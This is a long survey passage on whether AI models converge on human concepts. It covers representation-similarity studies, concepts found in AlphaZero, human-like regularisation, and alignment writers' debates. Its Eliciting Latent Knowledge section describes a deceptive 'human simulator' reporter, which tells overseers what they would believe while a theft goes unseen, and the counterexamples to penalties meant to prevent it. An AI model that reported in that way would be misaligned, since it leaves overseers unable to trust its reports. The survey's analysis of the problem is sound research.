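Several groups re-examined this evidence in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Wider networks describe each input with more numbers, which inflates some measures when there are only 1,024 inputs. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 scores will look high even if the models have nothing in common.

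Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the captions many times, so that each picture had a random one, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. This gave them a threshold that unrelated data would exceed only 5 percent of the time. They then rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with zero for anything below the threshold. To take invented numbers, an observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 shrinks to 0.17, whereas 0.14 with a threshold of 0.02 only falls to 0.12.

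The correction affected some measures much more than others. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities among all inputs at once. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that stronger models become more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

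### How fine is the agreement?

Neighbours in a set of 1,024 pictures may have little in common. A photograph of a car might have other vehicles as its neighbours because the set contains no similar car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the vision model could reasonably pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model could just as reasonably pick a caption about the same make of car.

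The overlap persisted when each list covered the nearest 1 percent of the set instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Koepke and colleagues infer that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the contents of each category differently. They also found that, among the newest language models, better models no longer agreed more with vision models.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected to the contrast that Gröger and colleagues had drawn. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so the measures differ in two ways at once. You and colleagues added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one network. They then counted the links that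 each pair of models shared. This overlap survived calibration in all 204 pairs and generally rose with the models' capability.

Next, they counted a shared link only to the extent that the two models agreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the lengths in the two models, each relative to that model's typical long distance, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the link counts for 0.91 with τ = 1, for 0.39 with τ = 0.1, and for almost nothing with τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1, agreement between the models fell to less than 40 percent of its original level, for neighbours and trees alike. Any stricter test would lower the scores, but under this one larger models also no longer had a clear advantage. On this evidence, the models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how closely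 those things are related.

A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) challenged all three of these studies in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they examined, these links made up about 88 percent of the links that two trees shared. Comparing trees was supposed to measure global structure, but it therefore mostly repeats a local comparison of nearest neighbours.

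Shi and colleagues also found that the calibration itself can remove a trend. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, and in some model families this level grows faster with model size than the score does. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

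Their own results are fragile too. Some families had only three sizes of model, too few for a statistically convincing trend. In another family, scaling the activity differently before the comparison reversed the trend, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, the measure that had held up under everyone else's corrections.

Shi and colleagues argue that overlap falls on Koepke and colleagues' larger sets at least partly because the comparison is finer. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024. That is true, but some models still agree under the finer comparison. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting weights kept nearly all of their overlap. Pairs of vision models lost some, and vision–language pairs lost most, falling from 0.091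 to 0.0085. So networks can agree at this finer level, but models trained on different kinds of data mostly don't.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that caption quality explains why newer language models had seemed to stop converging. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated only weakly or moderately with scores on a general knowledge exam when the captions were short, noisy ones from the web. With careful human descriptions, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematical word problems, which depends less on knowing what things look like.

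With good captions, the best vision–language pairs scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues also used sets of 1,024 items. Their result restores the trend for broad categories but leaves the finer disagreement unchanged.

### Weight decay as a cause of convergence

Shi and colleagues also tested whether regularisation makes networks converge, using a network simple enough for exact proofs. The network compresses its input x with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix W, so its output is WEx. As in the two-layer example of Braun and colleagues, different pairs of matrices can give the same output, and more data can't distinguish between such pairs. For example, if E and W were single numbers, E = 4 and W = 1/4 would give the same output as E = 1 and W = 1.

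Weight decay penalises the sum of squares, which is about 16.1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so it favours the second. In the experiments, none of the 48 pairs of networks trained without a regulariser matched in their neighbours or distances at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, networks matched reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards. Starting from very small weights, a form of implicit regularisation, had the same effect.

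The result only partly held for ordinary image networks. With 250,000 training images, these networks agreed about neighbours in all 96 pairs even without weight decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Weight decay did remove an additional disagreement about distances. In both cases, weight decay made networks agree with each other without using any information about people.

### From shared representations to shared steps

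Similar representations would matter more if networks also used them in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines this by finding, for each word, the direction in a model's activity that makes the model most likely to produce that word. The directions in language and vision models mostly matched after a single rotation. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to part of a picture's representation in a vision–language model, that model named a different object.

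This comes closer to testing function than counting neighbours does, because the intervention changed what the model did. A rotation also preserves every distance, so the match is closer than we would expect from the comparisons of inputs. But a vision–language model has learned from text as well as pictures, so the transfer is less surprising than it would be in a model trained only on pictures.

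Other evidence suggests that the steps differ. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Usama and Chang in which the similarity between language models was 0.875 just before they committed to an answer and 0.274 afterwards. The models were also more alike on problems they all failed than on problems they solved. These are CKA scores, so chance may have inflated them. Still, if the pattern is right, models can encode a problem similarly and then process it differently.

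### Agreement among models is not agreement with people

Apart from the colour map, these experiments compare models with other models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly, as additional support.

A vision model that agrees with a language model may also agree indirectly with people, because people wrote the text. This suggests that vision models share some broad human categories. But people also took the photographs, chose what to put in the middle of the frame and wrote captions about what they noticed. The two models could agree because both learned from these choices, even if the world itself doesn't force those categories on every learner.

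Models can also share features that people lack, such as the imperceptible ones behind many adversarial examples, and a high similarity score between models doesn't distinguish these from human-like features. Testing whether models learn human concepts from the world or from human data requires a capable learner trained without human examples.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best available case. It was given the rules of chess but no human games, learned by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any person. Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched it for human concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022).

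They used concepts that a conventional program can calculate for any position. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops, while others were broad scores for things like king safety and mobility. They tried to predict each concept's value from a sparse weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network, and repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training, which ran to a million steps. Many concepts became easy to predict, often within the first few tens of thousands of steps.

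AlphaZero's piece values also came to be close to those people use. Chess books give a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. McGrath and colleagues used the number of each type of piece on each side to predict the network's estimate of who was winning, and the weights in this prediction approached the conventional values during training. Piece counts explained the network's estimates early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later, which is also the order in which beginners usually learn.

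AlphaZero's openings developed less like those of human players. In recorded games, people at first nearly always moved the king's pawn and only gradually took up alternatives, whereas AlphaZero began by trying many first moves and narrowed them down. It still ended up with many of the same concepts as people.

This is better evidence for natural abstractions than any comparison of models trained on human data. The concepts can't have come from human games, so they must have come from chess itself or from the network's inductive bias. But a weighted sum shows only that the network contains the information, and McGrath and colleagues chose their concepts from human chess in advance, so their method could not find a concept that people lack.

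### Concepts that people did not have

Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for such concepts in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025). They collected positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one continuation to another, then looked for a direction in the network's activity along which positions in the preferred line scored higher than those in the rejected one. They used a sparsity penalty to keep each direction simple.

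Most directions found this way may not mean anything, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which did not yet choose the right moves, on a few positions that illustrated the candidate concept. They kept the concept only if this version then chose the right moves in new positions more often than it did after training on unrelated positions. They also required the concept to be easier to construct from the network's activity when it processed its own games than when it processed games between people.

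Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied similar positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and attempted a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. These figures are rough because there were only four players, few puzzles each and no comparison group. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from learning to expect unusual moves.

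Even so, the study suggests that a system can have concepts that the best human players lack but can partly learn. It doesn't show how common such concepts are, because the filter removed every candidate that another network failed to learn from a few examples. Any concept too complicated to teach this way would never have reached the grandmasters.

The result fits Olah's conjecture reasonably well, since concepts beyond the human ones did appear above human level. But the fully trained network still had the human concepts, which fits Bob's richer latent better than a move away from human concepts. Chess also makes agreement unusually likely, because AlphaZero and a grandmaster see the same 64 squares, follow the same rules and try to win, whereas a person and a superintelligence might not divide the world into the same parts.

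A system can be much stronger than people and still have concepts that fail in some situations, as the weaknesses of superhuman Go programs show. A system and a person can also share a concept but use very different algorithms. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second when it played, while a grandmaster who has learned one of its concepts has to apply it after looking at only a few.

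## Attempts to make the human-like solution the cheapest one, since 2020

Ordinary regularisation favours whatever solution is simplest for the machine. Researchers who want a network to work more as people do can penalise it for doing otherwise, or fix part of the human solution in place and train the rest around it. Nobody can write down a penalty for being unlike a person, so researchers have to pick something they can measure and hope that human-like thinking comes with it.

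### A fixed copy of early vision

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues tested 30 image networks on adversarial examples, pictures with tiny alterations that fool networks but not people. They also measured how well each network predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Networks that predicted these responses better also tended to be harder to fool, with a correlation of 0.85.

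They then replaced the first layers of ResNet-50 with a fixed simulation of V1. Its filters respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations, in proportions that match measurements from primates. Because real neurons respond a little differently to the same picture each time, the simulation adds random noise, with a variance equal to each unit's activity. Training could change only the layers after the simulation.

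The table gives the percentage of pictures that each version recognised. The corrupted pictures contained noise, blur, bad weather or digital artefacts. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains a network on altered pictures.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Normal pictures | Under attack | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| With simulated V1 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
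| With adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |

The simulated V1 tripled accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on normal pictures by about four points. Most of the protection depended on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by about 31 points, while accuracy on normal pictures rose by 2.6. But adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half the total improvement, so the filters mattered too.

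It is less clear that the network became harder to fool *because* it resembled a brain. The version without noise predicted V1 neurons about as well as the version with it, but was far easier to fool. Adversarially trained networks also predicted the neurons about as well as the simulation did, without any information about brains. That is some evidence for convergence, since training these networks to ignore tiny changes made their early stage more monkey-like.

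The method copies only one stage of vision, and the later layers can still rely on texture or backgrounds. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the simulation to the processing before V1 and also reports better robustness.

### Charging for wires

Brains also have to economise on connections, because nerve fibres take up space and energy. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues applied a similar cost to small recurrent networks, in which units feed activity back to one another. They gave every unit a position in space and trained the networks to minimise, in simplified form,

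total = task loss + λ × sum of (connection strength × connection length)

A connection of strength 0.5 between units four steps apart is then penalised as much as a connection of strength 2 between neighbours. The full penalty also depends on how easily signals spread between the two units.

The trained networks shared several features with primate cortex. Units with similar functions clustered together in modules, short paths linked the modules, and single units responded to mixtures of variables. Achterberg told the University of Cambridge that the need to solve problems with few resources helps to explain why brains look the way they do.

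The modules are not very surprising, since the penalty discouraged long connections. The mixed responses are more interesting because the penalty doesn't specify what a unit should encode. They are a similarity in representation, whereas the other features concern wiring.

Later models use real anatomy. *Cortically Embedded RNNs* (2025) places the units at locations on the cortex and sends stimuli only to units in primary sensory areas. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, only the spatially embedded networks predicted brain activity recorded by functional MRI, and only when they used the brain's actual arrangement of regions.

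These results may not carry over to much larger networks. In *Paying the Price for Reach*, Aslan and Nitschke (2025) found that the emergence of efficient wiring depends on network size.

### Training on human judgements of similarity

A more direct approach is to ask people which things seem alike and train networks to match their answers. Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat say that the starfish is the odd one out. Lampinen and Greff (2025) report in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that most vision models choose the cat, because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

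Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues already had millions of human judgements about pictures, but the pictures showed only 1,854 objects. A large model trained directly on so few pictures soon overfits and loses many of its earlier skills. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in November 2025, describes a way to avoid this.

They started with a large pretrained vision model, left its weights alone, and learned one linear transformation of its representations:

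x′ = Wx + b

Here x is the model's representation of a picture, and W and b are learned. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, so that pictures mostly kept their nearest neighbours. The resulting "teacher" chose the same odd one out as people in 61.7 percent of test cases. Because people disagree with one another, no model could be expected to exceed about 66.7 percent.

The researchers then applied the teacher to a million ImageNet pictures that nobody had compared. They sorted the pictures into clusters and repeatedly drew two from one cluster and one from another. For each trio, they turned the teacher's three similarity scores into probabilities that each pair was the closest. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They then trained other models, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving the students'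 weights too far from their starting values.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on new judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models had agreed with the majority 36 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. After training, the models agreed 66 to 69 percent of the time. One person agrees with the majority of the others about 62 percent of the time. A model can exceed that because it has learned to predict the typical answer, which leaves out individual quirks.

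The models' uncertainty also became more human-like after training. Its correlation with how long people took to answer on these trios rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Before training, one model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits with the same colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals.

The students also got better at ordinary tasks. In 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, they classified pictures more accurately after seeing one labelled example of each category. On a set of natural photographs that often mislead networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* describes the computation required as minimal.

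Here, the more human-like representation was also more useful. But the one-example tests used categories that people had drawn up, such as kinds of bird, flower and scene. A network that already groups things as people do has an advantage in learning these, but would have none with categories useful only to a machine. The teacher was also a powerful model, so some of the improvement may have come from its other knowledge rather than from the human judgements.

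Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that similarity depends on context, which their models do not include, and may vary between people and cultures. They also doubt that perfect agreement with people is always desirable, since human judgement has many flaws.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary network, a single concept is usually spread over many units, and each unit contributes to many concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by restricting the number of nonzero weights. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

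To see whether this helped, they devised 20 simple tasks, such as ending a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the loss at a fixed target. The remaining *circuit* was about 16 times smaller than the one in ordinary (dense) models that predict text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the text has to end. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activity, but it mostly failed when they removed the circuit.

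*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

However, a method that people can read is not necessarily one they would use. Another of Gao's circuits determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A person would probably match each bracket with its partner or keep a running count. The circuit instead gives every opening bracket a positive score, averages the scores over the whole text so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

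Suppose an opening bracket scores 1, every other token scores 0, and the threshold is 0.15. If a list of ten tokens has two opening brackets, the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average drops to 0.1 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same error, so sparsity probably revealed the strange method rather than creating it.

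Other circuits look more like human methods. To work out whether a variable holds text or a set of items, one model links the variable's name to its assigned value, then uses the name to find that value later. A programmer who had forgotten which it was would also look back at the assignment.

People can't explain much of their own thinking, such as how they instantly recognise a friend's face. A pressure towards small, legible circuits therefore favours methods that people can follow. These exclude much of what brains do and include some things that no brain does. For someone who has to check an AI system's work, methods that are easy to follow may be more useful than human-like ones.

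Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Enlarging a model without adding non-zero weights made it both more capable and easier to read, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading dense ones, and that very capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

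"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" describes a partial way round the extra compute that sparse models need. The method trains sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activity of one into the activity of the other. Changing a sparse model's unit for quotation type and carrying the change across the bridge made the dense model much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

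### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment research organisation, set a weaker requirement than human-like thinking. A machine could use any concepts, provided that it could translate them honestly when people asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examined whether a regulariser could guarantee honest translation.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let the diamond be stolen and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent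 the trick.

So the designers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly:

- The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's activity corresponds to the diamond and converts it into human terms.
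- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The translator and the simulator differ only when the footage would deceive a person, in which case the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. As with the notebooks and pencils, both solutions fit the training data equally well. If the people who label the data make occasional mistakes, the simulator fits better, because it reproduces them.

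Better-informed labellers don't solve the problem in the worst case. ARC considers giving labellers AI assistants to extend their understanding of the world, but a simulator could then simulate the assisted labellers, and would still miss any trick they couldn't understand. The regulariser therefore determines which solution is learned, and even a very weak penalty would be enough to decide it.

### Why the gap between ontologies decides the price

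A complexity penalty looks promising at first, because the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world.

But the length of the dictionary depends on how different the two ontologies are. If the predictor has a variable for each object, "the diamond is in the room" is a short entry. If it has a variable for every point in space, the translator must search those points for something diamond-shaped. If it works with atoms or fields, the entry gets longer still. The simulator's length stays the same in every case, because it needs only the predicted footage and a model of a person.

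Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator is 1,000 units long and the translator needs entries for 50 human concepts. At 5 units per entry, the translator is only 250 units long and is favoured for being shorter, but at 40 units per entry it is 2,000 units long and the simulator is favoured instead. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator needs only a few entries while the simulator still needs most of its model. Each entry could then be longer before the translator outgrew the simulator, but there is no obvious limit to how long an entry could become.

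How complex a translator must be to give honest answers therefore depends on whether machines converge on human representations. If they do, ordinary simplicity bias may select the translator without special effort. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because a translation can exist and still be very long.

### Other penalties and their counterexamples

ARC tried penalising computation time instead. The simulator has to work through its model of a person to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But looking things up also takes longer as the predictor grows. If the predictor had ten trillion variables, an answer might depend on a great many of them, while the time needed to simulate a person would stay the same.

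This counterexample works only if the human reasoning needed in training is fairly easy. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but the translator would probably fail on those too and so gain no advantage. Christiano and colleagues thought a cleverly chosen dataset might still make the idea work, and found it more promising than a penalty on complexity.

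"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses a penalty on reading "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes last. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera shows. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether a person will ever see the rip, so it would incur a higher penalty.

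The counterexample is a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that nobody could ever notice, and only then decides whether to steal anything. Between the tampering and the decision, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not that it *is* safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either claim will stop too early and give the wrong answer.

Another proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator, like a dictionary for a single language, would produce nonsense if attached to a different predictor, while a simulator would work with any predictor that encodes footage in the same way. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of the right predictor and outputting nonsense when attached to any other. The description might be short even for a huge predictor, just as a few physical laws can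 govern a vast number of atoms.

The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for new ideas. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a translator distinguishes between real and faked diamonds that look the same to a person. A bad reporter could also earn that reward by adding randomness to its answers.

These counterexamples come from a deliberately pessimistic method. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They have not shown that a real reporter trained with a complexity penalty would mislead anyone. They worry most about messy differences between ontologies, where the machine's internal activity doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

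Muttenthaler's teacher model is slightly reassuring about present systems. A single linear transformation brought a vision model close to the limit of human agreement about everyday objects, which suggests that translating between the model's representations and human concepts is simple in this case. But picking the odd one out of three pictures is much easier than reporting a hidden theft, and the result is not evidence about systems that understand the world better than people do.

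When the report came out, Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that the worst-case problem has a solution, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project that does practical work on the problem. It notes that the usual way to find out what a model has learned is some version of asking it, which a human simulator would defeat.

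### What happens when the pressure stops

Suppose engineers give a network a human-like solution, then train it further with ordinary weight decay and no special penalty. If another solution fits the data equally well with smaller weights, weight decay will pull the network towards it. If the human-like solution fits the data better, weak weight decay will hardly move the network.

Training can also weaken a human-like feature that interferes with the task. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, the networks first became organised around the brain's geometry, then partly lost this structure as they learned the task.

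Developers face the same trade-off as the optimiser. Someone who cares only about normal photographs would gain four percentage points of accuracy by removing the simulated V1, and someone who wants a capable language model won't spend 100 times as much on a sparse one. The pressures towards human-like solutions last only while somebody insists on them, whether for safety, for research or because a regulator requires it. ARC anticipated this problem and wanted a solution that needs only slightly more computation than a system without an honest reporter.

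Developers have more reason to keep training models on human similarity judgements, because it made the models more useful. How long they keep doing so may depend on the task. Human groupings help most when a system has to learn a human category from one or two examples. With a million examples, the system could learn the category without them, and in a field where people have no useful categories, human groupings might hinder it.

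## The dispute among alignment writers since 2022

Whether machines will share human concepts matters in practice to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. If a machine's concepts are close to ours, the honest reporter in the vault example needs only a simple translation between them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He added that even someone who could see past GPT-3's billions of numbers would probably find little that translates into human thinking.

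He also responded to the objection that language models learn from human writing. He argued that words record only the surface of thought and that no dataset contains the processes underneath, so a network can't copy them directly. In his view, a network clever enough to work out those processes would be using its own intelligence to do so, and would no longer be thinking by imitation.

Text leaves a lot out. The written working for 47 × 36 contains 282 and 1,410, but it doesn't record whether the writer remembered that 6 × 7 is 42 or counted it out. Still, a learner can sometimes recover a hidden process because that process is the simplest explanation of the evidence it leaves. Yudkowsky is right that the data don't force a network to think as people do, but training may still lead it to do so.

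Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, replied the same year that Yudkowsky was far too confident. Christiano thought AI systems might well learn much of how to think by predicting people, even if language captures little of human thought, because prediction gives such quick feedback. He thought they might also acquire most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and experiment, in a way human scientists would recognise. And because they are fast and cheap to run, they could transform the world, and take over alignment research, well before they understood much that people don't. He argued only that nobody knew enough to rule out AI systems thinking like people, without predicting that they would.

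### Drawing a plan at random

In April 2023, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated the pessimistic case in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans, written in some formal language, that would achieve a very hard goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Shorter plans are more likely to be drawn. Bensinger thinks carrying out the chosen plan would almost certainly kill everyone, because most plans that achieve something so hard also gather resources and remove possible threats.

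He says people find this surprising because nearly every impressive plan they have seen came from another person, and people have much the same values and thinking styles. He expects machine learning to produce systems closer to the randomly drawn plan than to anything a civilisation of brilliant humans would write.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, called the intuition behind Bensinger's argument "wildly wrong". He objected that gradient descent doesn't pick at random from all the weight settings with a low loss. Several commenters thought he had misread Bensinger, who had already weighted plans by length. Some evidence also supported the commenters, since Mingard and colleagues had found that training behaves much like sampling weight settings at random, where most settings produce simple functions.

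Jacob Cannell, who has argued since 2015 that brains and neural networks work in essentially the same way, made a better objection. He pointed out that preferring short plans differs from preferring simple models of the world from which a learner then makes plans. For example, the shortest directions to a railway station that work might be "two kilometres north-east", over garden walls and across the tracks. A planner with a simple street map would never produce them, even though its own directions would be longer. Networks learn something more like the map, so a plan's length is a poor guide to whether they will produce it.

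Pope also objected more generally that any training process counts as random sampling under some weighting, so a pessimist has to specify the weighting and show how it differs from human learning. A commenter called dxu asked why it isn't enough that the two differ at all. Pope answered that people's inductive biases also differ from one another. He gave the example of patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, who have an unusual architecture but don't develop wildly alien values.

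Another commenter thought that the gap between a person and a network would be much bigger than the gap between any two people, and that whoever expects things to go well has the burden of proof. Researchers can measure the gap, at least in part, but no experiment on networks will settle who has the burden of proof, because that depends on how much risk one is willing to accept.

### A sparse hairball

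Pope had set out his view a month or so earlier, in a long response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had described the space of minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope thought a very sparse hairball was a better picture. Real data with many dimensions almost never fill their space evenly, and instead cluster along thin, twisted strands with vast gaps between them. He expected the minds that anyone could build to cluster in the same way.

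Pope's most concrete example is a training method that lets a network with about 30 million parameters change in only 40 directions, so the networks it can produce lie in a space of at most 40 dimensions. Normal training has no such restriction, but Pope expected its results to occupy only a tiny part of the full parameter space too.

He gave two reasons to think that people and AI systems would end up similar. First, both build a model of their surroundings mainly by predicting what comes next, then use a little reinforcement learning to direct that model towards something useful. The researchers who developed language models were mostly looking for whatever worked on text, not trying to copy the brain, yet they arrived at much the same method as the one that evolution produced. Second, few sources of data are big enough to train a powerful system, and most of those consist of human writing.

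Bensinger replies to such arguments that human brains contain a lot of complicated machinery, which an AI wouldn't acquire just by being raised like a child. Pope doubts there is so much of it. He compares the genome to the code that sets up a network's training, and the connections between neurons to the network's weights. On this comparison, evolution could shape how people learn but couldn't write much of what they know directly into their brains. As evidence that the learning process is general, he mentions that when people lose a sense, the brain reassigns the regions that served it. The transformer is similarly flexible. Engineers designed it for language, but it can also recognise images and process audio with almost no changes.

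The 40 dimensions are weak support for any of this. They show that networks with the same design and data can't differ much from one another, but two groups of minds can each vary little internally and still be very different from each other. The shared recipe is better evidence, but it is very general. A mouse presumably also learns by prediction and reward, and nobody expects it to think like a person. Pope could reply that a mouse has a much smaller brain and has never read anything, but that would mean size and data explain more of the similarity than the recipe does.

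Pope also responded to an argument by Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, that people are kind partly because they understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. Pope answered that language models share this feature, because the mechanism that moves information around inside them can let the emotions of a character they are modelling influence their decisions about that character. But he considered such effects very weak. He noted that many people enjoy imagining their enemies in terrible pain despite the shared machinery, and that newer models no longer showed the effect in one of his own examples.

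Pope considered writing a full essay on whether brains and networks converge in their inductive biases, but doubted it was worth the effort. He expected to find evidence on both sides, slightly or moderately favouring convergence, with unclear implications for alignment.

### The Solomonoff predictor

Cannell was much less cautious. He wrote that language models are "extremely human, not alien at all". He concluded that people and language models must learn very similar internal models because they learn from basically the same data, with similar objectives and with methods that approximate Bayesian inference.

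The objection came from dxu, in *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*, a page that gathers this user's contributions to the forum LessWrong. It concerns an ideal predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. The predictor considers every program that would have produced the data seen so far, and gives each one the weight

weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

Solomonoff induction combines the predictions of all programs that fit the data, giving shorter programs more weight. A 10-bit program that fits the data counts eight times as much as a 13-bit program that fits equally well. No real computer could run this predictor, because it has to try infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

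Such a predictor could meet all of Cannell's conditions. It could receive the same data as a person, it would be perfectly Bayesian, and its objective would be to predict the next piece of data, as Cannell said of brains and language models. But dxu thought it obvious that it wouldn't think like a person. If dxu is right, meeting the conditions isn't enough to make a system think like one. Showing that AI systems have human concepts would require looking inside them, and dxu had not seen an investigation that did this satisfactorily.

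Cannell replied that the predictor would be more human than dxu thought, because it would "effectively" recreate human brains. Human writing comes from human brains, so the best way to predict it with unlimited computing power is to simulate a universe that contains the writers. To dxu, this confirmed the objection, because people don't predict their friends by simulating every neuron or model the rest of the universe in full detail. Even if a system contains simulated people, they need not be the part that makes its plans.

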